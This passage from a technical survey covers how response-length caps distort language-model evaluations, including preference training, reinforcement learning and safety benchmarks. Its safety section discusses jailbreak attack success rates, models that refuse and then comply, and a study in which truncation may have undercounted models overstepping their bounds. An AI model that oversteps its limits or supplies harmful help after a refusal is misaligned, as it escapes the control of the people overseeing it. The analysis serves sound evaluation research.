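Kanai and colleagues compared decoding-time methods, and their main win rates all come from responses capped at 128 tokens. With GPT-4 as the judge, their new method beat best-of-n in nine of 12 combinations of dataset, model and reward model, lost in one and tied in two. Counting draws as half a win, its win rates ranged from just under 50% to about 57%.

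Each of these win rates comes from three trials of 100 prompts, so its standard error is up to about 3 points. The overall pattern favors the new method, but only two of the leads are larger than twice their standard error. Most of the individual rankings are therefore uncertain even at 128 tokens, and a modest effect of the cap could change several of them.

The cap probably also affects decoding-time methods differently from trained models. When a trained model uses greedy decoding, a higher cap only extends the same response. With best-of-n, a higher cap can change which response is selected, because the reward model compares 1,024 openings at a cap of 128 tokens but longer texts at 512. For example, the best opening might lead to a repetitive answer, while a duller one leads to a useful example that appears only at the higher cap.

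The method that Kanai and colleagues propose uses the reward scores to decide what to generate next. It writes 32 responses, adjusts the model's internal state toward those with high rewards and repeats this 32 times. A higher cap would change the scores in the first round, and therefore the responses in every later round. ARGS, which they also tested, adds a reward to the score of each possible next token and always picks the token with the highest total, so its first 128 tokens would stay the same under a higher cap.

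A higher cap could therefore help one of these methods more than another, and we can't tell which from the 128-token results. Cutting long responses back to 128 tokens would not settle it either. For ARGS, that would reproduce the original short responses, but for best-of-n it would give the openings of responses that the reward model had chosen by scoring much longer text.

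## What a length limit during training does to the trained model

A length limit during training changes the model's weights, unlike a limit during evaluation, so the model may write differently even when it is later allowed much longer responses.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose reinforcement learning began with a limit of 8K tokens. When the researchers then tested it with a limit of 32K, its average response had shrunk from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K. This was an improvement, since the shorter responses took less compute and were about as accurate on AIME 2024. But a researcher who compared this model with one trained by another method at 32K would be comparing the limits as well as the methods.

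### What preference pairs lose

DPO adds up a score over the tokens in a response, leaving out any beyond the training limit. Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem match for 400 tokens, and then only the preferred one gets the last line right. With a limit of 256 tokens, the two texts are identical and their scores cancel, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Worse, if the solutions also differ slightly in their opening sentences, the model learns to prefer one opening because of a label that was based on the last line.

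Cutting a response also removes its end-of-sequence token, so the model can't learn from that response where to stop. If the limit cuts only the longer response of a pair, the shorter one keeps its end token. Training then encourages the model to stop at that point if the shorter response is preferred, and discourages it otherwise.

How much a length limit during training matters probably depends on the starting model. A model that has already had supervised fine-tuning has seen many complete responses, whereas Chaudhry's counting experiments started from a model without instruction training. In those experiments, leaving the end-of-sequence token out of RFT greatly increased truncation.

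### Cutting both responses to the same length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, deliberately shortened preference data. Their method, prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They compared POET with cutting each response to a percentage of its own length, and also tried combining the two by equalizing the lengths first and then keeping only a percentage. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B.

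| Method and cut | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, percentage of each response | 14.1% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| DPO, equal lengths first | 23.5% | 24.9% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| SimPO, percentage of each response | 12.5% | 17.0% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| SimPO, equal lengths first | 19.9% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

Training on responses of equal length nearly doubled DPO's win rate, from 12.9% to 24.7%. Cutting responses by a percentage raised DPO's win rate by only 1 to 4 points and lowered SimPO's by 3 to 8.

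The cuts also changed the order of the methods. SimPO led DPO by 7.1 points when both trained on whole responses, but DPO led by 4.3 when each response lost its last quarter. With equal lengths and no further cut, they were within a point of each other. This is the most direct evidence here that shortening the training text can change which alignment method wins. However, it comes from one starting model, with training settings that the SimPO researchers had chosen for whole responses.

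#### Why equal lengths help

Xiao and colleagues argue that POET works because it concentrates training on the opening of a response, where a bad choice can spoil the rest. To test this, they cut 1,000 pairs at various points, had models complete the openings and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of the preferred openings scored higher even when the openings were very short. The gap grew as the openings got longer, but by less and less.

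Removing the difference in length may matter more for DPO, which tends to lengthen responses. Xiao and colleagues also tested SamPO, which counters length bias by scoring a random subset of tokens and gives the opening no special weight. It reached 22.4%, achieving about four-fifths of POET's gain. D²PO, which gives early tokens much more weight than later tokens, reached only 15.1%. POET also made DPO's responses 11% to 19% shorter across four starting models.

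That explanation doesn't fit SimPO as well, because SimPO already averages over tokens. SamPO gave it no benefit, while POET raised its win rate by 4.2 points and made its responses longer. Later tokens may be easier to predict, which would raise the average for long responses. Comparing responses of equal length would remove that advantage.

POET did not improve every score. With DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. In one SimPO setup, the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.8 points. The researchers link that loss to response pairs whose preference order changed after truncation, and they warn against using POET when the end of a response decides its quality, as in mathematics.

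Neither experiment tested the ordinary kind of training limit, which is a fixed number of tokens. Such a limit would cut two responses to the same length if both exceeded it, and would narrow the difference in length if only one did. A researcher who sets a low limit to save memory might therefore accidentally give DPO some of POET's benefit, and give SimPO less of it.

### Training on the first half of each response

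Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested percentage cuts more widely in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They trained reward models based on Google's Gemma-2B using the opening part of each response, then measured how often the models picked the better response on RewardBench, a set of labeled pairs.

| Training data | Full | 50% kept | 40% kept | 33% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
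| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Training on 40% to 50% of each response worked about as well as training on full responses, and it worked better on RLHFlow. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the result isn't limited to text written by models.

The totals do not show some large changes within categories. With 40% of the Skywork data, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. On RLHFlow, the improvement at 50% came almost entirely from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. A reward model trained on half-responses can therefore match the total accuracy of one trained on whole responses but differ in which categories it judges accurately. Chat accuracy changed much less on the other datasets. With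 half of each response, it fell by 2.5 points on RLHFlow and 1.3 on SHP, and rose by 1.5 on UltraFeedback.

Qi and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data. Its length-controlled win rate was 21.5% before training and 24.9% after training on full responses. It was 25.2% after training on half of each response, 24.9% with 40% and 23.5% with a third. With a quarter, it was 21.1%, so the whole benefit of training was gone. The drop from 24.9% to 21.1% is small only because training on full responses had added just 3.4 percentage points.

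#### Enough data or a forgiving benchmark

Short data may suffice in these results because a response that starts well usually continues well. The completion experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports this explanation. Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO model with its starting model token by token and found that their predictions differed most near the beginning of a response. If DPO mainly changes how a response opens, training may not require the rest of the response.

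Another possibility is that the benchmarks rarely depend on how a response ends. The AlpacaEval judge did read complete responses, but they came from a model that could already write competent endings before DPO. To show what the missing halves could have taught, a test would need many pairs with equally good openings and different endings, such as a correct and an incorrect final answer. Neither study trained and tested on pairs chosen that way. The reward model that scored the completions may also give higher scores to responses with good openings, in which case its scores are not independent evidence.

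Both explanations are probably partly right. The results support using shortened pairs for small adjustments to a model that already writes well, at least with DPO, but not with SimPO, which did worse under every percentage cut, or for tasks where the end of the response determines its quality. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on truncated data is "shallow alignment" that may raise scores without bringing a model closer to human values.

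### Three ways to treat capped responses in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, the model writes its own training responses, and the experimenter must decide what to do with those that reach the cap. The usual choice is to score them as failures. Another is to leave them out of the update. A third is to subtract a penalty that grows as a response approaches the cap. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced this formula for the gradual penalty:

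penalty = (length − 16,384) ÷ 4,096

A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, before any penalty for length. The penalty applies between 16,384 tokens and the cap of 20,480. Shorter responses lose nothing, and a response at the cap loses a full point.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem. GRPO scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training encourages responses with positive scores and discourages those with negative scores, more strongly the further the score is from zero.

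| Response | Scored as a failure | Left out | Gradual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, under 16,384 tokens | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.05 |
| One correct, 18,432 tokens | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.65 |
| Two wrong, under 16,384 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| Two cut off at 20,480 tokens | −1.00 | No update | −1.35 |

The middle column assumes that capped responses still count toward the group's average. DAPO counts them this way, according to *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post by the practitioner kalomaze.

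#### Scoring them as failures

This treatment encourages the model to finish within the limit, but it also discourages sound reasoning that only needed more tokens. If all eight responses to a hard problem reach the limit, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Training pushes a model to finish within the cap only when its training responses reach the cap. This may be why the GRPO models in Chaudhry's comparison still hit the cap so often on the harder test, even though capped responses received zero reward throughout training.

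#### Leaving them out

Leaving capped responses out of training avoids punishing good but unfinished reasoning, but it also removes the penalty for not finishing, while a finished wrong answer still counts against the model. *EasyPPO* (2026) describes an extreme result with PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. When the researchers left capped responses out of the updates to both the model and the critic, the reward among finished responses rose, but the truncation rate approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. A model's score depends on how many responses finish and how accurate those responses are, and this treatment trains only accuracy. To counter this, the researchers kept capped responses in the critic's training, which restores some pressure to finish.

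The collapse isn't inevitable. In *DAPO*, excluding responses cut off at the length limit from the training update raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), excluding them helped at a training limit of 8K tokens, but at 32K, scoring them as failures worked better, particularly on programming, and made responses shorter. This is probably because many responses cut off at 8K were on their way to a correct answer, while most of those cut off at 32K were not.

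kalomaze argues against ever leaving them out, since users will still encounter the long responses that training ignored. The post cites Open-R1, a Hugging Face project in which training rewards rose while test results got worse, but concedes that too many other things varied to prove the cause.

#### The gradual penalty

A gradual penalty discourages long responses, including correct ones, even before they reach the cap. In the worked example, it also penalizes a response that gets cut off more than a finished wrong answer, so it can encourage a model to finish with a guess.

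Adding the gradual penalty raised DAPO's AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%. The published figures come from adding one technique at a time, so the gain might differ if the techniques were added in another order. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the treatments on Countdown, a number puzzle. Leaving out capped responses produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty produced the shortest, but neither improved the results. The researchers think the penalty limited how much the model explored.

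The point at which the penalty starts also matters. DAPO starts it at 80% of the cap. *ReSPO* (2026) starts it at 4,096 tokens, half of the cap, so a correct response that runs to the limit receives zero total reward. Training this way rewards the model for shortening many responses that would not have been cut off.

#### How the treatment can decide a comparison

Suppose a researcher trains one model with ordinary GRPO, scoring responses cut off at the length limit as failures, and another with a new variant that excludes those responses. The GRPO model will probably finish more often and do better under a short evaluation cap. The new variant might do better under a longer cap, or it might just write longer responses that are no better. Either result could come entirely from how each method treats cut-off responses, rather than from the rest of the new method.

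RFT already handles truncated responses, because its checker normally rejects any response with no final answer. The model therefore trains mostly on solutions that fit within the cap. If the cap is tight, those are mainly short solutions to easier problems. Comparing GRPO and RFT at the same training cap thus also compares how each method teaches the model when to stop.

### Raising the training cap

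The largest study of training limits is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They developed a training recipe called ScaleRL and fitted a curve to each run's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems:

gain so far = eventual gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the computation used, in GPU-hours, M is the value of C at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With a cap of about 14K tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model had a fitted accuracy ceiling of 61.0% and an M of 2,542 GPU-hours. With a 32K cap, the ceiling was 64.5% and M was 11,272 GPU-hours.

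By these fits, after 5,000 GPU-hours the 14K run had made about 79% of its eventual gain and the 32K run about 18%. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that the shorter cap was better, although the longer one later overtook it. The same pattern appeared on AIME.

The 3.5-point difference in ceilings is not much larger than the 2-point margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. If they also scored each run's held-out responses under its own training cap, part of the difference would come from evaluation.

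The ScaleRL study also shows that a length cap can make a method unstable. When 10% to 15% of training responses reached the cap, performance usually deteriorated and did not recover without intervention. This happened to a version of GRPO after about 6,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL kept truncation below 5% for most of its training, partly by interrupting long reasoning traces. At a random point between 10K and 12K tokens, the software inserted a sentence to tell the model that time was up, leaving it 2K tokens for its answer. Replacing the interruptions with a gradual penalty brought no improvement. GRPO's poor result in that comparison is therefore partly due to its instability under a 14K cap.

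Some developers start with a short cap to save computation and raise it later. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) used a 16K-token cap for 1,200 training steps, discarding unfinished responses, then raised the cap to 32K. The model's responses grew to more than 13K tokens, so further training can reverse at least some of the shortening. Training at 32K from the start gave competitive results but took longer.

Raising the length limit during training can also make a model's text worse. When *MiniMax-M1* (2025) extended training from 40K to 80K tokens in stages, wrong responses lengthened faster than right ones and reached each new limit first. Training then discouraged the late parts of long responses too strongly, and text quality fell.

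### Whether a short cap mislabels hard problems

A training cap might also distort which problems appear too hard to learn. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) reexamined an earlier claim that reinforcement learning hardly improves a model's performance on some problems, even though the model occasionally solves them. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 mathematics problems with a cap of 1,024 tokens. The original study's scripts defaulted to a cap of 5,120.

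One study tested whether its shorter length cap had changed which problems counted as hard. It used one trained model to generate 128 responses to every problem at each cap, and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. It measured agreement between two sets of hard problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Raising the cap reduced the truncation rate from 9.6% to 3.2% but changed the set of problems no more than repeating the test did. The sets from the two caps had an agreement of 0.898, while sets from two separate runs at the same cap had an agreement of 0.877. Most of the changes involved problems close to the 10% threshold, where a few lucky or unlucky responses can change the label.

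This is good evidence that the shorter evaluation cap did not create the hard set. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the training cap, because Chakma and colleagues did not retrain the model at 5,120 tokens. In their training runs at 1,024 tokens, the model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at about a third of the rate for problems the original study had called learnable. A longer training cap might have changed that rate.

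A length limit during training could plausibly slow learning on hard problems. A model trained with GRPO learns from a problem only when the responses in a group earn different rewards. With eight responses and a 10% chance of success on each, that happens 57% of the time. If the limit cut off half of the responses that would have succeeded, the chance of success would fall to 5%, and the model could learn from only 34% of groups. It would then improve more slowly on that problem, even if the problem were still labeled hard.

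## Safety scores at short and long response lengths

Safety evaluations give a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses or how often it produces harmful text. A generation cap can raise or lower either count. It lowers measured harm if it cuts off the harmful part of a response, for example when the model refuses at first and then helps anyway, but raises it if it removes a late warning or correction that a judge would have considered. Which effect is larger depends on where each kind of text appears and on the scoring rule.

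### Where harmful text begins

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a filter that checks responses as a model writes them, uses the word onset for the start of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe. Only the content counts, so a disclaimer or refusal before the onset doesn't make the response safe. If later text doesn't cancel the harm either, the measured rate at any cap is simple:

harmful rate = share of responses whose onset comes before the cap

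For a fixed set of responses, this rate can only rise or stay the same as the cap increases.

Harmful text seldom appears at the very start of a response. *Kelp* (2025), which presents another filter of this kind, used a language model to find the first harmful word in each sample response. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of them. A response therefore can't be judged by its opening phrase, but the figure is less informative about a cap of 128 tokens, which would include many of the later onsets. Automatic labels may also place the onset too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and two existing filters tended to react before that point, perhaps because of individual keywords.

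Where harmful content starts in a response can change which alignment method looks safer under a length cap. Suppose that, without a cap, method A's model gives harmful responses to 20% of test prompts and method B's to 30%. A's harmful content always starts within 50 tokens, but two-thirds of B's harmful responses begin with 150 tokens of cautions and background. At a cap of 128 tokens, A's measured rate is still 20%, while B's falls to 10%.

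Late warnings affect a safety score only if the scoring rule gives credit for them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) grades each response from 0 to 2 on enablement, which is how much practical help it gives, and on legitimization, which is how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable. In most hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that gives detailed practical help scores 2 for enablement even if it ends by condemning the act. But a response that gives only general background and condemns the act in its last paragraph might score 1 for enablement and 0 for legitimization, and pass. If a length limit cut off that paragraph, a judge could treat the response as routine compliance, which scores 2 for legitimization.

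The judges' mistakes may also depend on response length. The automated judges that Maple and colleagues used passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. The researchers grade systems relative to one another, which removes errors common to all the systems, but they warn that errors that vary with response length remain.

### HarmBench and phrase matching

Many early evaluations detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and counted any response without one as harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that, with such matching, the number of tokens generated could change the attack success rate (the share of test prompts that get a model to produce the harmful behavior) by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not used a standard length, so the researchers considered those papers' results impossible to compare.

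The scoring rule limits which way the safety score can move as the length cap rises. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, so a higher cap only extends a response. If phrase matching searches the full text, extra tokens can add a refusal phrase but can't remove one, so measured attack success can only fall or stay the same. If the rule instead counts a response as harmful once harmful content begins, measured attack success can only rise or stay the same. Raising the cap can therefore make the same responses look safer under phrase matching and more harmful under a content rule.

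Mazeika and colleagues fixed response length at 512 tokens, which they considered enough for the score to stabilize. They trained a classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, to identify responses that fulfilled or clearly attempted the harmful request. Truncation matters less under this standard because half of a malicious program can count as an attempt, although vague or very short attempts don't count. They compared the classifier with phrase matching on human-labeled responses and on three kinds of unusual text.

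| Test | Accuracy of phrase matching | Accuracy of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labeled responses | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Refusal followed by compliance | 45.2% | 95.7% |
| Unrelated harmless text | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Harmful text on a different subject | 35.2% | 93.4% |

The classifier is much better at recognizing an abandoned refusal, but only if the cap leaves room for the part after the refusal.

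### Why 512 tokens can be too few

HarmBench's 512-token limit suited models such as Llama 2, which answered without a long reasoning trace. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), several small reasoning models bid in auctions. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, five of them had median traces of 980 to 1,474 tokens, so a cap of 512 would have stopped most of their responses before an answer. Harmful requests may need less reasoning than bids, particularly when the model refuses. But some models need far more tokens on other tasks. The three models in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) needed about 2,000, 18,000 and 23,000 tokens for 99% of their responses to finish.

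If a length cap cuts off a response during the reasoning trace, there is no final answer to score, and the trace is a poor substitute. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, contains 5,000 labeled responses from four reasoning models. In this set, 54% of traces and 55% of final answers were safe, but an unsafe trace did not always lead to an unsafe answer.

Predicting the answer from an unfinished trace is also difficult. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured how clearly a model's internal activity separated traces that ended in refusal from those that ended in compliance. The separation was strong at the first token, weakened through the middle of the trace and recovered toward the end.

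The same cap can leave models with different amounts of room to answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, began with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden reasoning counted toward the limit, and three of its six pilot responses stopped before the answer was complete. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent's reasoning did not count, so it could return more than 20,000 tokens and still finish. The main study raised the limit to 32,000 tokens.

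Recent safety evaluations often let the model write more than 512 tokens, then shorten the response before judging it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) allowed 16,384 tokens, removed the reasoning trace and gave HarmBench's classifier at most 1,024 tokens of the answer. A method for steering models toward safer text, also called *TRACE* (2026), allowed 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched off where possible, but its judge read only 512. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), the judges read the first 1,500 characters, about 375 tokens of English. The judges in these evaluations miss any harmful text that starts beyond their limits.

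Truncated responses can also count as good behavior by default. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tested whether models overstep their bounds. In one part of the study, GLM-5.3 reached its length limit in 44 of 600 text-based episodes, and the researchers labeled 43 of those as not positive for overstepping. They did not check whether the responses were otherwise complete. In the extreme case that all 43 would have been positive with a higher limit, the measured rate of overstepping would be about 7 percentage points too low.

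### DeepSeek-R1 at three caps

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared response caps of 256, 512 and about 8,000 tokens in *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*. They began every response with the marker that opens a reasoning trace, so DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned first. A judge model from the researchers' own company, HydroX AI, scored each response from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

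Shorter responses tended to score lower on safety overall, but the pattern varied by type of adversarial prompt. In two categories, scores rose with length, which the researchers attribute to added disclaimers and self-correction. In two others, scores fell as length increased beyond 512 tokens. The researchers suggest that longer responses gave the prompts more time to influence the model, or that the model's safeguards failed in long text.

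The cap is a simpler explanation for some of this. A reasoning trace can easily fill 256 tokens, so at the lowest cap the judge may have scored mostly unfinished reasoning. The researchers also found that reasoning took up a smaller share of the text at higher caps. A higher cap leaves room for an answer after the trace, which would lower that share by itself, but the researchers interpret the drop as a shift toward direct answers.

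The study covers one model and one judge, and presents the trends in charts without a table of scores. It is reasonable evidence that safety scores can rise or fall as responses get longer, but a weak basis for estimating by how much. The researchers propose a shorter length limit for the types of prompt whose scores fall with length. This might keep some harmful text from a product's users, but in an evaluation it would hide that text from the judge and make the model look safer than it is.

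### Diffusion models and the length of the blank space

A language diffusion model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, often out of order, rather than writing from left to right until it reaches a cap. The length setting is the number of blanks, and the model can take all of them into account at each step. A 128-token response is therefore a separate attempt to fill a smaller space, not the opening of the response the model would write with 1,024 blanks.

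*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open diffusion models on harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the models received only the request, about 1% of responses were harmful at lengths of 128 or 256 tokens and about 14% at 1,024. The researchers think longer responses have more opportunities to drift into unsafe content. Their main results use a length of 256 tokens, at which no model exceeded 3% on plain requests. Those results alone would make the models look much safer than they were at 1,024 tokens.

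At 1,024 tokens, the models sometimes produced repetitive or meaningless output. In the benchmark's adversarial tests, the harmful rate peaked at around 256 or 512 tokens and then fell, largely because the longer output was too incoherent to be harmful. A model can therefore have a lower harmful rate because it writes worse, even if its safety training is no better.

Length can also affect comparisons between safety-training methods. *A2D* (2025) tested several versions of LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model, against adversarial prompts. At 256 tokens, one safety-trained version had a higher attack success rate than the model without that training. Another version's rate was higher at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. A researcher who tested only the first version at 256 tokens might conclude that the safety training had made the model easier to attack.

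A diffusion model writes a new response at each length setting, so these results don't predict how an ordinary model's score would change with its length cap.

### A high cap that rarely cut anything off

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refused requests to gain power, reduce someone else's power or take power from others. Truncation had little effect on its overall results. The researchers switched reasoning off and capped responses at 5,000 tokens, the cap being mainly to stop responses stuck in loops. It cut off 2,194 of 495,936 responses, or 0.44%.

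The truncation rate was much higher in Swahili, at 5.37%. Two models, Amazon's nova-2-lite and NVIDIA's nemotron-3.5-lightning, produced 843 of the 989 truncated Swahili responses, and without these models the rate was 0.86%. Even with both models included, excluding truncated responses lowered the Swahili refusal rate for power grabs, in which the user takes power from someone else, only from 26.6% to 25.4%.

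Despite the small change, the judge scored truncated responses differently from the rest. Among all the power-shifting requests in Swahili, it counted 56% of truncated responses as refusals, compared with 17% of the others. In English the figures were 59% and 14%, though only 17 responses were truncated. In Chinese it counted truncated responses as refusals slightly less often than the others (10% compared with 14%). The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap in Swahili and English. It counts a response as a refusal if nothing significant in it advances the request, whether or not the model declined, so a loop of repeated text can count as a refusal.

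The effect on a single model could be large. The cap cut off 85% of nova-2-lite's Swahili responses. If the refusal rates of its truncated and finished responses differed by 39 points, as they did for the whole group, truncation would add about 33 points to its Swahili refusal rate. Martorell and colleagues excluded nova-2-lite and one other model from their language comparisons. Including them changed which languages differed significantly from the average, but not the broader conclusions.

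Provider errors and content filters cut short another 2,879 responses, more than the cap did, and the judge scored these incomplete responses too. Some of the measured behavior may therefore come from the systems of the companies serving the models rather than the models themselves.

The stability of these results depends on the high cap. Under the scoring rule, a response that declines at first but then gives significant help doesn't count as a refusal. With a cap of 128 tokens, the judge might see only the paragraph where the model declines and count the response as a refusal, even if the model would have gone on to write the whole plan.

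## A case study: response diversity measured at 40 tokens

Liu's study of repeated answers used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. It sampled ten responses to each question and capped each response at 40 tokens. For 40% of the questions, all ten responses counted as the same answer. Liu calls this repetition the "alignment tax" and attributes it to alignment training, more to DPO than to supervised fine-tuning.

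Repetition matters because some methods for catching a model's mistakes compare several responses to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If all ten responses agree, these methods detect no uncertainty, even when the shared answer is wrong.

### When two responses count as the same

The main measure compares pairs of neighboring words:

similarity = pairs found in both responses ÷ distinct pairs found in either response

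Responses with a similarity of at least 0.4 go into the same cluster. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions whose ten responses all end up in one cluster.

Liu doesn't specify whether the main tests use pairs of words or pairs of characters, but they almost certainly use words. In a separate test with character pairs, responses from Mistral-7B had an average similarity of about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.4 would have merged nearly all of them. But the same model averaged 7.87 clusters per question in the main measure.

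Two possible answers to one of the benchmark's questions are "If you eat watermelon seeds, they pass harmlessly through your body" and "If you eat watermelon seeds, they pass through your digestive system". Each has ten word pairs. Seven of the 13 distinct pairs appear in both, so the similarity is 0.54 and the answers go into the same cluster. If each answer continued for another 30 pairs and only three of those matched, the similarity would fall to 10 ÷ 70, or 0.14, and the answers would go into different clusters even if they agreed on every fact.

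Openings look alike partly because they often repeat the question. Later text varies more, since each sampled word changes the probabilities of the words after it. A 40-token cap therefore understates diversity by keeping only the part of a response where the wording is most predictable. At longer lengths the measure overstates diversity, because it counts responses as different even when they give the same answer in different words.

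The single-cluster rate also depends on the similarity threshold. According to Liu's appendix, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered the rate from 59% to 28.7%. The main text states that the rate rises as the threshold gets stricter, which is incorrect because a stricter similarity threshold should lower it.

### The test at 100 and 200 tokens

Liu tested the effect of the cap on the first 50 questions, using Qwen3-14B with its reasoning trace off.

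| Cap (tokens) | Questions with a single cluster | Single-cluster rate | Mean clusters per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 32% | 3.02 |
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 7.46 |
| 200 | 4 | 8% | 8.30 |

Liu reports a rate of about 0% for the base model, the version without alignment training, at all three caps. In a separate comparison on 200 questions, apparently with a 40-token cap, the base model had a rate of 1.0% and averaged 9.26 clusters, while the aligned model had a rate of 28.5% and averaged 3.58.

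Liu concludes that the effect is real at every length. The aligned model still repeats itself on about one question in 12 at 200 tokens, and the rate barely changes between 100 and 200, which suggests that truncation does not cause the remaining cases. Liu accepts that the earlier fall is partly mechanical, because word-pair similarity drops as text gets longer. Liu also argues that repetition matters most in short factual answers, such as those in medical triage, where people need to know whether the model is unsure.

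Part of this argument is persuasive, since ten responses that still share so much wording after more than 100 words probably do repeat one answer. Liu also advises researchers to measure the rate on their own model and to distrust sampling-based uncertainty if the rate exceeds 5%. Qwen3-14B would still exceed that threshold at 200 tokens.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Between 40 and 200 tokens, the gap in single-cluster rates shrinks by three-quarters, and the gap in the mean number of clusters shrinks by a similar amount. Liu doesn't report the base model's mean at 200 tokens, but it can't exceed ten with ten responses, so the gap is at most 1.7 clusters, compared with 5.7 in the 200-question comparison. The paper's abstract describes a range of 40% to 79% as robust to lengths of 40 to 200 tokens, but with the word-pair measure, only the direction of the result is robust.

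The sample is also small, at 50 questions. The change from 10% to 8% is a difference of one question, and the mean number of clusters was still rising, so it is too early to say that the effect has leveled off. The 95% confidence interval for the 8% figure (four questions) runs from about 3% to 19%. Liu reports that the difference from the base model is significant at the 5% level but doesn't name the test. An exact McNemar test, a standard choice for paired yes-or-no results, gives p = 0.125 if the base model had no single-cluster questions. Liu also reports that five questions had a single cluster at all three caps, which is impossible if only four did at 200 tokens.

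The argument about short answers also has a gap. The prompt in a medical product would normally specify short answers, and ten complete one-sentence answers might be more or less alike than ten longer answers cut off at 40 tokens.

Liu ran several other checks, but they can't show whether response length affected the result, because they apparently used the same 40-token cap and so covered only the openings of responses. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, lowered the single-cluster rate from 62% to 38%. Taking three samples instead of ten raised it from 40% to 46%. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one unlucky sampling setting.

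### Evidence from complete responses

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), an independent study, gives better evidence that aligned models give similar answers even when their responses aren't cut short. Karouzos et al. sampled 16 responses per question from versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They converted each final answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between answers to the same question. On TruthfulQA, the distance was 0.353 for the base model, 0.115 for the finished Instruct model, and 0.075 for the finished Think model, which reasons before it answers. Alignment training therefore removed 67% to 79% of the diversity on this measure.

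Over the same training, a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.46 to more than 0.60 on TruthfulQA. The aligned models were expressing similar content in more varied language. A measure based on word pairs would miss much of that repetition in long responses. Liu's 8% at 200 tokens may therefore underestimate how often the model repeats its meaning, just as 32% at 40 tokens may overestimate it.

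The effect extends beyond factual questions. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a substantial drop in semantic diversity when instruction-tuned models write stories. But losing variety isn't always harmful. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues found that part of the drop in diversity came from aligned models giving fewer wrong answers.

### Whether DPO is to blame

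To find the stage of training that causes the repetition, Liu compared successive versions of two models on 200 questions. The models were Zephyr, which starts from Mistral-7B, and Tulu 3, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B.

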